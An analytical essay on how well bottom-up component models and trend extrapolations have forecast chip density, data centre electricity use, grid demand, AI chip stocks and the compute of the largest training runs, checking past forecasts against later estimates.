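It is harder to predict when such trends will end. Engineers have a mixed record on this, although their knowledge of physical limits that do not appear in past prices should give bottom-up forecasts an advantage. By 2021, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had declared Moore's law finished. He has continued to say so, while manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors into the same area.

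But they have done so slowly. In the four years after late 2021, the density of the most tightly packed chips on sale rose by only about 35%. Doubling every two years would have increased it fourfold, so a forecast at that pace would have been too high by a factor of three. Some of this gap comes from timing, because the densest chip in 2021 was above the trend, and four years later a new generation was in production but not yet on sale.

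Industry roadmaps, which draw on detailed knowledge of manufacturing, were also too optimistic about how quickly chip features would shrink. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems once projected that half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines on a chip, would reach 8 nanometres in 2028. It now projects 2033. According to the roadmap, some of the delay is due to better chip design and advanced packaging, which reduced the need to make each feature smaller.

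That explanation makes the delay hard to interpret. Engineers may have run into a limit and looked for other ways to improve chips, or they may have found easier improvements and postponed the difficult ones. Either way, a roadmap for one dimension was a poor guide to the whole chip's progress.

Forecasts of computer memory show that experts can identify a real problem and still misjudge where it will be worst. In late 2021, one forecaster argued that chips had plenty of room to improve but that DRAM, a computer's main memory, had stopped getting denser. In a review four years later, the forecaster found that DRAM density was still doubling about every decade, faster than expected.

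The more serious problem was SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Even after a long period with little progress, TSMC and Intel promised to increase SRAM density by just under 20% in their next generation of chips. The forecaster correctly predicted that logic circuits would keep improving, but admitted missing how important the SRAM limit would become.

The forecaster was also too optimistic about new kinds of memory. In 2021 several technologies seemed able to replace or supplement existing designs, and with so many candidates, at least one seemed likely to succeed. None broke through in the next four years, and 3D XPoint, one of the best known, was abandoned. Manufacturers mostly continued to improve and stack familiar types of memory.

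Extrapolating the trend would not have forecast DRAM well either. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM prices fell 36% a year over 37 years, which amounts to a 90-fold fall per decade. Density is not the same as price, but if density grows only twofold a decade, prices are very unlikely to keep falling that fast. An engineer who said that DRAM progress had slowed sharply, but got the exact pace wrong, would still have been more useful than someone who extended the long-run price trend.

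Meanwhile, the performance of AI chips rose much faster than transistor density. Designers devoted more of each chip to the matrix calculations that AI models use, switched to less precise number formats and connected more memory and processors together. A forecaster who correctly predicted that transistor density would grow more slowly, but assumed that AI chip performance would too, would have been badly wrong.

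## Which method did better on the electricity use of data centres?

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use are harder to check than forecasts of solar prices, because most governments do not publish a total. Researchers usually have to estimate actual use, often with the same kind of component model that produced one of the forecasts. This gives component forecasts an advantage in many comparisons.

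### How the component model works

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, has published component estimates for American data centres since 2007. In simplified form:

electricity use = (servers × average power per server × hours in a year + storage + networks) × facility overhead

Facility overhead is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, so it covers cooling and power losses. Suppose a country has a million servers that draw 400 watts each on average. They use 3.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. If storage and networks add 0.5 TWh and the overhead is 1.4, the total is 5.6 TWh.

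The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of servers from market analysts' shipment data and an assumed lifetime. A server's average power depends on its utilization, or how hard it works. The researchers assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. For 2030, they assume 80% utilization for servers that train models and 20% for servers that run finished models for users. If power rises in a straight line with utilization, training servers average 84% of their rated power and the others 36%.

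Small changes to these inputs can change the forecast substantially. If the servers running finished models instead draw 30% of rated power when idle and have 30% utilization, they average 51% of rated power. In Smith and colleagues' model, a change of this kind raises the US total for 2030 by 21%.

Estimating current use requires data only on past shipments, but a forecast also requires estimates of future ones. Analysts can use actual orders for the first six months to two years, and after that they have to rely much more on judgement and trends.

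### Half of the grid

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that it was reasonable to project that half of the US electric grid would power the digital economy within a decade. In 2008 data centres still used less than 2% of US electricity, according to *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but that can't explain so large a gap.

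The projection looks like a trend extended too far, but it started from a component count. Mills had published the count in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal supply cooperative. It put the Internet's electricity use at 295 TWh, about 8% of the US total. At the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, checked its main inputs:

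| Component | Mills (TWh) | Berkeley Lab (TWh) | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five websites per server, not one; 0.3 kilowatts each, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Total based on minutes of calls, not 500 kilowatts per exchange |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kilowatts for a typical computer, not 1; fewer hours online |
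| Home computers | 31 | 5 | Same as for office computers |

Routers and the manufacture of equipment made up the other 53 TWh. Overall, the corrections reduced Mills's total about eightfold, to roughly 37 TWh.

Mills assumed that a typical mainframe used nearly as much power as one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The estimate for web servers was 25 times too high because it combined two fivefold errors. All the large errors raised the estimates.

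Some of the corrections were guesses too. Koomey and colleagues had no data on the average number of websites per server, so they assumed five, and they called their results preliminary. But they often chose generous values. For example, they allowed 200 watts for a computer and its accessories, although the computer and monitor they cited drew about 130 watts together.

National electricity statistics also contradicted Mills. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, cites growth in US electricity sales of 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year afterwards, while Internet use rose dramatically. Berkeley Lab had by then counted all office, telecommunications and network equipment and estimated that it used about 3% of US electricity, compared with Mills's figure of 13% for the whole digital economy.

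Much of the projection's error therefore came from its starting level. In the projection, the share grew 3.8-fold in ten years, from 13% to half of the grid. The same growth from 3% would have led to about 12%.

### The doubling that did not happen

American data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to the National Academies' *Context on Data Center Energy Use and Impacts* (2025). In a 2007 report to Congress, the US government projected that their use would double again by 2011 if current trends continued. Koomey later estimated that use had grown by about 36% between 2005 and 2010, and Berkeley Lab's 2016 report lowered that estimate to 24%. The projected doubling was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6.

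The summary of the 2016 report, which Koomey quotes in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, helps explain the error. Server shipments grew 15% a year from 2000 to 2005 but only 5% a year from 2005 to 2010. Shipments fell in 2009, probably because of the recession, and companies had also started using virtualization, which lets one machine do the work of several servers. Someone who studied data centres closely might have foreseen the spread of virtualization, but neither method could have been expected to predict the recession.

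### Forecasts from data traffic

In 2015 Andrae and Edler, researchers affiliated with Huawei, published a global proxy extrapolation. They multiplied projected data traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, with three rates of efficiency improvement. Their forecasts for 2030 ranged from 1,140 to about 8,000 TWh, and the highest would be 28% of the world's projected electricity demand.

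Forecasts like this are very sensitive to the assumed efficiency gains. If traffic grows 25% a year and electricity per unit of traffic falls 20% a year, total electricity use stays the same. If electricity per unit falls only 10% a year, total use grows almost sixfold in 15 years.

Kamiya and Coroamă also argue that traffic is a poor proxy, because electricity use depends more on how much data centres compute and store. Streaming a film, for example, moves a lot of data but needs little computation.

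Masanet and colleagues (2020) instead used a component model to estimate that the world's data centres consumed 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018. Efficiency gains and the move to large cloud data centres had almost entirely offset the growth in demand for computing. This result undermined the traffic forecasts, but because it was an estimate of past use, it does not show that a component forecast made in 2015 would have been accurate.

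Forecasts for 2020 allow a fairer comparison. Besides Andrae and Edler's, they include forecasts from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the university researchers Belkhir and Elmeligi, the French think tank the Shift Project, and EDNA, an intergovernmental programme on connected devices. Malmodin and colleagues, relying largely on companies' reported electricity use, estimate that data centres used 223 TWh that year.

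| Forecast for 2020 | Published | Method | TWh | Forecast ÷ 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae and Edler | 2015 | Data traffic | 345–1,200 | 1.5–5.4 |
| IEA | 2017 | Components | 200 | 0.9 |
| Belkhir and Elmeligi | 2018 | 12% growth a year | 990 | 4.4 |
| Shift Project | 2019 | Data traffic | 650–900 | 2.9–4.0 |
| EDNA | 2019 | Data traffic, from the IEA's starting level | 220 | 1.0 |

The component forecast did much better than most of the extrapolations. But the extrapolations' failures were not independent, because The Shift Project adapted Andrae and Edler's model and repeated many of its errors. The forecasts also had different horizons, five years for Andrae and Edler's and only three for the IEA's.

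Part of the error again came from a starting level that was too high. Andrae and Edler's middle scenario had data centres using 397 TWh in 2015, while an estimate based on company data was 220 TWh. EDNA also extrapolated from traffic, but it started from the IEA's lower figure and looked only a year ahead, and its forecast was almost exactly right.

The ranking also depends on which estimate of the outcome is correct. The Borderstep Institute, a German research group, estimated that data centres used 270 to 380 TWh in 2020. If that estimate is correct, the IEA's forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and Andrae and Edler's lowest scenario was about right. Their highest scenario was far too high under either estimate. Andrae has since lowered the middle forecast for 2030 from 2,967 TWh to 974 TWh.

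### The growth that the component model missed

Bottom-up forecasters did not predict the end of the plateau. In its 2016 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues found in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that use reached about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

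The 2023 figure is 2.4 times the projection, but most of the growth came after the forecast period. A straight line from 70 to 73 TWh gives 72 TWh for 2018, about 5% too low. If use had then grown at a constant percentage rate until 2023, it would have reached 106 TWh in 2020. Shehabi and colleagues found that growth was speeding up, so the true figure for 2020 was probably lower. That would make the 2020 forecast too low by a factor of at most about 1.5, and at least 70 of the 100 TWh added between 2018 and 2023 would have come after the forecast ended.

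This comparison slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy because a starting estimate that was too high partly offset projected growth that was too low. Shehabi and colleagues lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 to about 60 TWh. By their figures, electricity use grew by about a quarter from 2014 to 2018, while the 2016 report had projected growth of about 3%.

The scenarios were also poorly calibrated. Besides the nearly flat projection, the 2016 report included scenarios in which greater efficiency reduced electricity use, but none with rapid growth. Use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in every scenario.

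The rise of AI, to which Shehabi and colleagues attribute the miss, explains only part of the later growth. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, the 2024 report estimated that AI servers used 40 TWh in 2023. Even if these servers had used nothing in 2018, they would account for two-fifths of the increase, or somewhat more with their share of cooling. Adding 40 TWh to a flat forecast of 73 TWh gives 113 TWh for 2023, still far below 176 TWh. The total number of servers had also started growing in 2017, and Shehabi has pointed to the growth of social media and the COVID-19 pandemic as other causes.

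Whether trend extrapolation would have done better depends on which past growth rate is used. According to the 2016 report, electricity use grew by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and 4% from 2010 to 2014. Extending the most recent rate from 70 TWh in 2014 gives about 74 TWh for 2020, almost the same as the component forecast. The average rate since 2000 gives about 103 TWh, and the rate from 2000 to 2005 gives about 150 TWh. The average rate since 2000 may have given the closest forecast, but in 2016 there were good engineering reasons to expect the recent slowdown to continue.

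### What the large review can and cannot settle

Kamiya and Coroamă graded studies of the global electricity use of data centres from "low" to "very high" quality and compared their figures for 2023. The studies graded "low" all used proxy extrapolation, and their figures ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. The figures from studies graded "high" ranged from 210 to 440 TWh.

These grades are not independent evidence that component models are more accurate, because they partly reflect the choice of method. Kamiya and Coroamă had planned to use fixed criteria, but found this too difficult and graded the studies subjectively. They took the quality of the method into account, and they generally regard studies that rely mainly on proxy extrapolation as low quality. They also gave a "high" grade to a European study that Kamiya had co-written. There is no obvious sign that they favoured EDNA, which commissioned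 the review, since they graded its successful 2019 forecast only "low-medium".

Grouping the studies by method avoids the problem with the grades. Figures for 2023 averaged 790 TWh in studies that used proxy extrapolation and about 390 TWh in component studies. Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate is 300 to 380 TWh, so the proxy figures were about twice as high. But the comparison is an unequal test of the two methods because it mixes forecasts made years earlier with estimates made after 2023.

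The strongest check in the review comes from company data. Kamiya and Coroamă collected figures from 60 large operators, whose data centres used around 200 TWh in 2023. They scaled this up to cover missing companies and added smaller data centres, which gave 300 to 380 TWh. This check is only partly independent, because they estimated some companies' figures themselves and took their figure for businesses' own data centres, 71 TWh, from Masanet and colleagues' component model. Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 46 publications and found that weak sourcing is common in this field.

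### Forecasts for 2030

Kamiya and Coroamă note that in past disputes the lower estimates were closer to the truth. They calculate that the world's data centres will use 600 to 800 TWh in 2030 if growth continues at its 2018–2023 rate, or 1,100 to 1,400 TWh if AI raises growth to 20% a year.

Recent component forecasts are much higher than the first of these ranges. Smith and colleagues expect data centres in the United States alone to use 649 TWh in 2030. If the country kept its roughly 40% share of data centres' global electricity use, the world total would be about 1,600 TWh. Past exaggeration is therefore a poor reason to dismiss high forecasts now.

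Component forecasters also disagree with each other. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States in 2030 was about 430 TWh, a third below Berkeley Lab's, although the two models are broadly similar. Smith and colleagues say the difference shows how sensitive long-term forecasts are to assumptions about shipments. Their range of 521 to 843 TWh excludes the IEA's figure. They call it a stress test and give it no probability, so nobody can assess its calibration.

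Even counting chips has become harder. Between the 2024 and 2026 reports, market analysts cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by up to half. They raised their revenue forecasts over part of that period because they expected companies to buy fewer but more powerful chips. A forecaster who updated only the number of chips would have lowered the electricity forecast far too much.

Consultants have changed their forecasts even more. In January 2023 McKinsey projected 35 gigawatts of US data centre capacity in 2030, but by September 2024 it projected over 80. Boston Consulting Group raised its 2030 forecast within nine months from 335–390 TWh to 800–1,050 TWh. The newer forecast started from 325 TWh in 2024, but Berkeley Lab now estimates that data centres used 192 TWh that year.

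That 192 TWh is also within the range of 185 to 230 TWh that Berkeley Lab's 2024 report gave for 2024. This is weak evidence of good forecasting, because the laboratory published the range only in December 2024 and estimated the outcome with the same model.

### Duplicate requests for grid connections

Utilities often forecast demand from customers' connection requests. This can count the same data centre several times, because developers may apply in several places and build wherever they can get power first.

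Data centres and other very large users had requested more than 700 gigawatts of power across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, according to a Reuters investigation in BNN Bloomberg's *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). In Texas, requests rose from 48 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 474, and the state froze new connections for data centres while it investigated which projects were real.

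Smith and colleagues' forecast implies about 148 gigawatts of connections for all American data centres in 2030, if they use half their capacity on average. The requests in these regions alone total about 700 gigawatts, almost five times as much. At the same 50% rate, they would use about 3,100 TWh a year, or three-quarters of the electricity the United States consumed in 2024.

Some reports on this problem come from groups with a stake in the outcome. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). The consultancy argues that duplicate requests cost developers little, and that many utilities have little reason to question the requests because utilities earn returns on new power plants and lines. If the demand never appears, other customers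 may have to pay for the plants and lines.

The consultancy also checked the demand forecasts by converting the planned growth in US demand into a number of chips and comparing this with its own forecast of global chip production. The US projects planned for 2025 to 2030 would need 90% of the added supply, although the United States currently accounts for less than half of global chip demand. This is good evidence that developers will not build everything they have planned, but the 90% figure depends on how fast chip production grows.

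Koomey (2026) is more cautious in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, calling inflated and duplicate requests an open question. Koomey's consulting firm wrote the report with GridLab, a non-profit that advises on electricity grids.

The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization, surveyed 25 utilities in 2024. According to the National Academies, the utilities acknowledged that many requests from data centres were duplicates but still described the volume as massive. Five of the 22 utilities that answered the question had requests exceeding their whole system's peak demand.

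Some of the warnings about inflated requests have proved correct. BNN Bloomberg reports that major utilities cut their demand figures after they began requiring upfront payments or similar commitments. Real projects may also open late.

But forecasters can discount inflated requests, so these do not always make forecasts too high. A 2024 forecast by S&P Global Commodity Insights, based on utilities' projections that Kamiya and Coroamă warn may count some projects twice, put the electricity use of American data centres at 355 to 385 TWh in 2030. That is little more than half of Berkeley Lab's latest component forecast.

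## How well did forecasts of AI chips, data centres and training runs hold up?

Few forecasts of AI computing power are old enough to check, but several from 2022 to 2025 have now reached their target dates. Bottom-up forecasts and trend extrapolations both came fairly close on the world's total chip capacity. Forecasts of the largest training runs did worse, because a company that doubles its chips does not have to use them all on one model.

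### Total chip capacity

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Romeo Dean estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 8.5 million H100s at the end of 2024. He predicted that it would reach 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026.

The best source for actual AI chip sales is Epoch AI's database. Its quarterly estimates add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. They cover only part of the last quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI separately estimates a total of about 20 million by the end of that year.

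| Millions of H100-equivalents | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's later estimates | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.1 (too low) |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 (too high) |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13 | 1.2 (too low) |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 1.1 (too low) |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1x | 2.9x | 1.4 (too low) |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was 10% below the outcome, which is well within the uncertainty of the sales data. This accuracy was partly luck, because Dean's starting estimate was too high and the growth forecast was too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

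Dean's starting level may have been more accurate than it looks. Dean and Epoch AI almost agree on sales in 2024, so the gap comes from older chips. Dean assumed 4 million from before 2024, minus some that had gone out of use, while Epoch AI's estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million. Those estimates cover only Nvidia and Google, and Epoch AI has no data from before 2022.

Epoch AI says these omissions matter little because other companies made less than 10% of the total in early 2024. But its own estimates for that quarter put the combined share of AMD, Amazon and Huawei at 25%. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the database is missing about half a million H100-equivalents, which is a third of the gap.

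### Were the components right?

A component forecast can be accurate because the errors in its parts happen to cancel, so the parts are worth checking. Dean expected chip efficiency (speed per unit of chip area) to rise 1.35-fold in 2025 and the total area of chips produced to rise 1.64-fold.

Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia allow a rough check. Dean's numbers imply that an Nvidia Blackwell chip has twice the area of an H100. On that basis, Nvidia sold the equivalent of 4.0 million H100-sized chips in 2024 and 5.3 million in the first nine months of 2025, so its annualised sales rose 1.76-fold. The chips' speed per unit of area rose 1.36-fold.

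Both parts of the forecast were therefore close for Nvidia, the largest chip designer. The match is impressive given that Dean had taken the efficiency figure from a 1.35-fold trend in speed per chip, while Nvidia's average speed per chip roughly doubled. Combining that trend with a count of chips would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

### What the trend would have given

Dean's forecast should be compared with a trend calculated at the same time. Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year fits 2025 better than Dean's figures, but Epoch AI calculated it in January 2026 using 2025 sales, so it was not a forecast of those sales.

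A better candidate is an older Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had doubled every ten months since 2019, or grown 2.3-fold a year. This estimate comes second-hand from EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page on AI inputs. The page's figures for AI companies stop at the end of 2024, so the estimate probably predates AI 2027.

The trend underestimated growth in the stock of Nvidia chips, which is what it describes. In Epoch AI's database, that stock grew 2.3-fold in nine months, from 4.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in September 2025. Counting chips from before 2022 would make the increase slightly smaller.

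Applied to all AI chips, the same trend gives very different forecasts for the end of 2025 depending on the starting level:

| Starting level | Forecast for end of 2025 | Error factor (outcome 20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's 8.5 million at end of 2024 | 19.6 million | 1.02 |
| Epoch AI's later 6.9 million at end of 2024 | 15.8 million | 1.3 |
| 4 million in mid-2024, from the EA Crux Project's page | 14 million | 1.4 |

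A forecaster in April 2025 could have used the first or third of these starting levels, but not the second. The trend would have slightly beaten the component forecast with Dean's starting level, but would have done clearly worse than it with the EA Crux Project's figure.

The two methods' predicted growth rates are a cleaner comparison, and they hardly differ. Dean expected 2.1-fold growth in 2025 and about 2.25-fold a year over the whole forecast. Extrapolating the trend gave 2.3-fold, and actual growth was 2.9-fold. Neither method predicted the acceleration, so 2025 provides almost no evidence about which is better.

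*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in the same month as AI 2027, found a somewhat faster trend, with the computing power of leading machines growing 2.5-fold a year. That trend would have been a better guide, but it concerned the largest machines, and the study estimated that its dataset covered only 10% to 20% of total AI supercomputer capacity.

### The forecast for 2026

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026 will probably be too low. You estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chip designers will sell about 33 million in 2026, which would bring the total to 53 million. Li estimates that raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, which implies a similar total. These figures use data from 2026, so they are early estimates of the outcome rather than rival forecasts.

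The total would be as low as 40 million only if sales in 2026 were about 20 million, or 1.5 times those of 2025. Shipments from Broadcom, a large supplier that produces Google's TPU chips, grew much faster than that. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the company shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates for all TPUs in mid-2025 were between 0.6 and 0.8 million a quarter.

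Bogaart and colleagues report some signs since 2024 that growth is slowing, but say the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If the total reaches 53 million, Dean's forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.3, which is a small error for a forecast made 20 months ahead.

### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, compared its own forecasts with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" score, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

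The team judged growth in computing power "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Computing power did better than most other subjects. When the team averaged across categories such as computing power and benchmarks, overall progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of those 15 predictions concerned computing power, so it had nearly half the weight in the second average.

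The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because its main uncertainty about AI's future is how capable a given amount of computing power will make a model, and it can track capabilities directly. That is reasonable for judging a scenario about AI capabilities, but the seven predictions are the relevant ones for comparing methods of forecasting computing power.

Total capacity may have grown faster than "on pace" suggests. On a logarithmic scale, growth from Dean's starting estimate of 8.5 million to the actual 20 million was 1.14 times the predicted progress. Starting from Epoch AI's later figure of 6.9 million raises the score to 1.42. Changing only the estimate of the starting level can therefore change a pace score considerably.

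Dean's forecast for the leading company was also close. He predicted that it would have 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 million, for a training run lasting from July 2025 to February 2026. By Epoch AI's later estimates, OpenAI had 1.64 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year after accounting for more efficient chips, compared with the 3.4-fold growth Dean had expected.

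### Are data centres opening on time?

Companies usually announce completion dates for data centres well in advance, but those dates are hard to check, partly because companies define "operational" differently. Epoch AI notes that some use the date when a site first draws power, while others use the date when its computers come online. A site could be on time by one definition and months late by the other.

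Epoch AI dates the stages of construction itself, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts construction as starting when images or permits show land clearing or building work. It assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time to install racks and networks. If the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it is before counting the building as operating.

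To find when a site reaches one gigawatt, Epoch AI also has to estimate its power from the visible cooling equipment. Depending on fan speed, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. But Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure for comparison.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.5 in power is equivalent to an error of about six months. Satellite data can therefore reveal a delay of a year more reliably than a delay of one quarter.

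Estimates of delays also depend on which projects they include. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that estimates published in 2026 by two other research firms, Sightline and SynMax, count speculative projects. Suppose that two of 10 projects that have power and chips on order run late, along with eight of 10 speculative projects. Half of the 20 projects are late, but only a fifth of those likely to receive chips soon are. Someone forecasting computing power who applied the 50% figure to the chip supply would expect far too much disruption.

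Company announcements can also prove accurate. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" (AI chips) online by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's sales from 2022 to October 2025, excluding the special models for China, average about 1.4 H100-equivalents per chip. If OpenAI has the same mix, it has about 1.2 million chips, which roughly matches the promise. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its estimate on a power figure that OpenAI disclosed.

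Despite any delays to individual projects, the largest sites grew faster than the trend in early 2025 suggested. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power of leading machines had doubled every nine months and their power needs every year. In the newer data on sites, power needs doubled every ten months. Epoch AI finds that the record computing power for a single data centre has since doubled every seven months, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Over two years, doubling every seven months instead of nine leads to a record about 1.7 times as high.

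This is only a loose test, because the two series overlap by several months and a data centre may contain more than one supercomputer. But trend extrapolation missed an acceleration here, as it did for total chip sales.

### Nesov's forecast for Abilene

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Used together, the chips could perform a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

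The first large model from the site used far fewer chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, probably Abilene. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that Huang described plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

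These reports support Nesov's number but don't show whether his timing was right. The planned 400,000 GPUs match the bottom of the range, although the plan may include more than one site. In September the GPUs were still only planned, and the deadline in Nesov's forecast is the end of December.

The smaller training run also doesn't prove that construction is late. OpenAI must have started training months before it released GPT-6, when it had fewer chips available, and it may have kept some of those chips for other work. About 100,000 Blackwell chips need roughly 270 megawatts including cooling, less than a quarter of the 1.2 gigawatts that Nesov's full system would use.

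As a forecast of an actual training run in 2026, Nesov's figure has so far been too high by a factor of about four, based on the number of chips. As a forecast of what the site could do, it may turn out to be right or a few months early.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projection of the largest run

In 2022 Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest models for several decades ahead, with growth eventually slowing to the pace of Moore's law. It used an aggregate trend and chose not to forecast chip prices or spending separately.

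Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast growth could last about eight more years, 20% to about 12 years and 5% to about 18. It then simulated 10,000 paths. The median for 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI called the results projections, not predictions, and did not expect them to be especially accurate.

The grade depends heavily on whether "2025" means the start or the end of the year. According to another Epoch AI analysis, the first model in its database above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Google's Gemini Ultra had already reached about 5 × 10²⁵ in 2023. In January 2025 the record among released models was therefore between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, very close to the projection. By the end of the year it was 5 × 10²⁶, more than six times the projected median and well above the projected range.

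Elsewhere in the projection, Epoch AI says the median path would pass 10^34.36 FLOP around August 2046. A straight line between its figures for 2040 and 2050 reaches that amount 6.8 years after the 2040 figure, so "2040" must mean roughly the start of 2040. The figure for 2025 should likewise apply to January.

Drawing the same kind of line between the figures for 2025 and 2030 gives a projection for later dates:

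| Date | Median projection (10²⁶ FLOP) | Range (10²⁶ FLOP) | Largest known run among released models (10²⁶ FLOP) | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.8 | 0.2–1.4 | 0.5–1 | Yes |
| February 2025 | 0.9 | 0.2–1.7 | About 3 (Grok 3 and GPT-4.5) | No |
| July 2025 | 1.5 | 0.3–3.1 | 5 (Grok 4) | No |
| December 2025 | 2.8 | 0.4–6.4 | 5 (Grok 4) | Yes |

The median of Epoch AI's projection was never off by more than a factor of about 3.3, which is good for a projection made three years earlier. Extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 trend would have done far worse, giving a figure about 2,000 times too high after five years. Epoch AI used a larger dataset with a slower growth rate and also allowed for a slowdown.

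The ranges were less successful. They apparently covered two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of outcomes, yet the record was above them for much of 2025. One reason is that the projected paths are smooth, while a single new training run can raise the record severalfold in a day. A forecaster can allow for this by widening the range for any particular date.

Dating models by when developers trained them would also change the result. Nesov estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5 in 2024, so by training date the true record was probably outside the range in January too.

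### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

The industry-wide trend held up better than a popular pattern based on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another 100-fold increase would have meant about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. If GPT-4.5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-5 based on the 100-fold pattern was at least seven times too high.

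Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a shift from pre-training to post-training. A model learns to predict huge amounts of text in pre-training, and developers then improve its behaviour and problem-solving in post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training.

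Around September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that developers could then get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. It warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

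OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, time and high-quality training data. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not wait, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Although the run was smaller, OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of this went on experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before paying for a long pre-training run.

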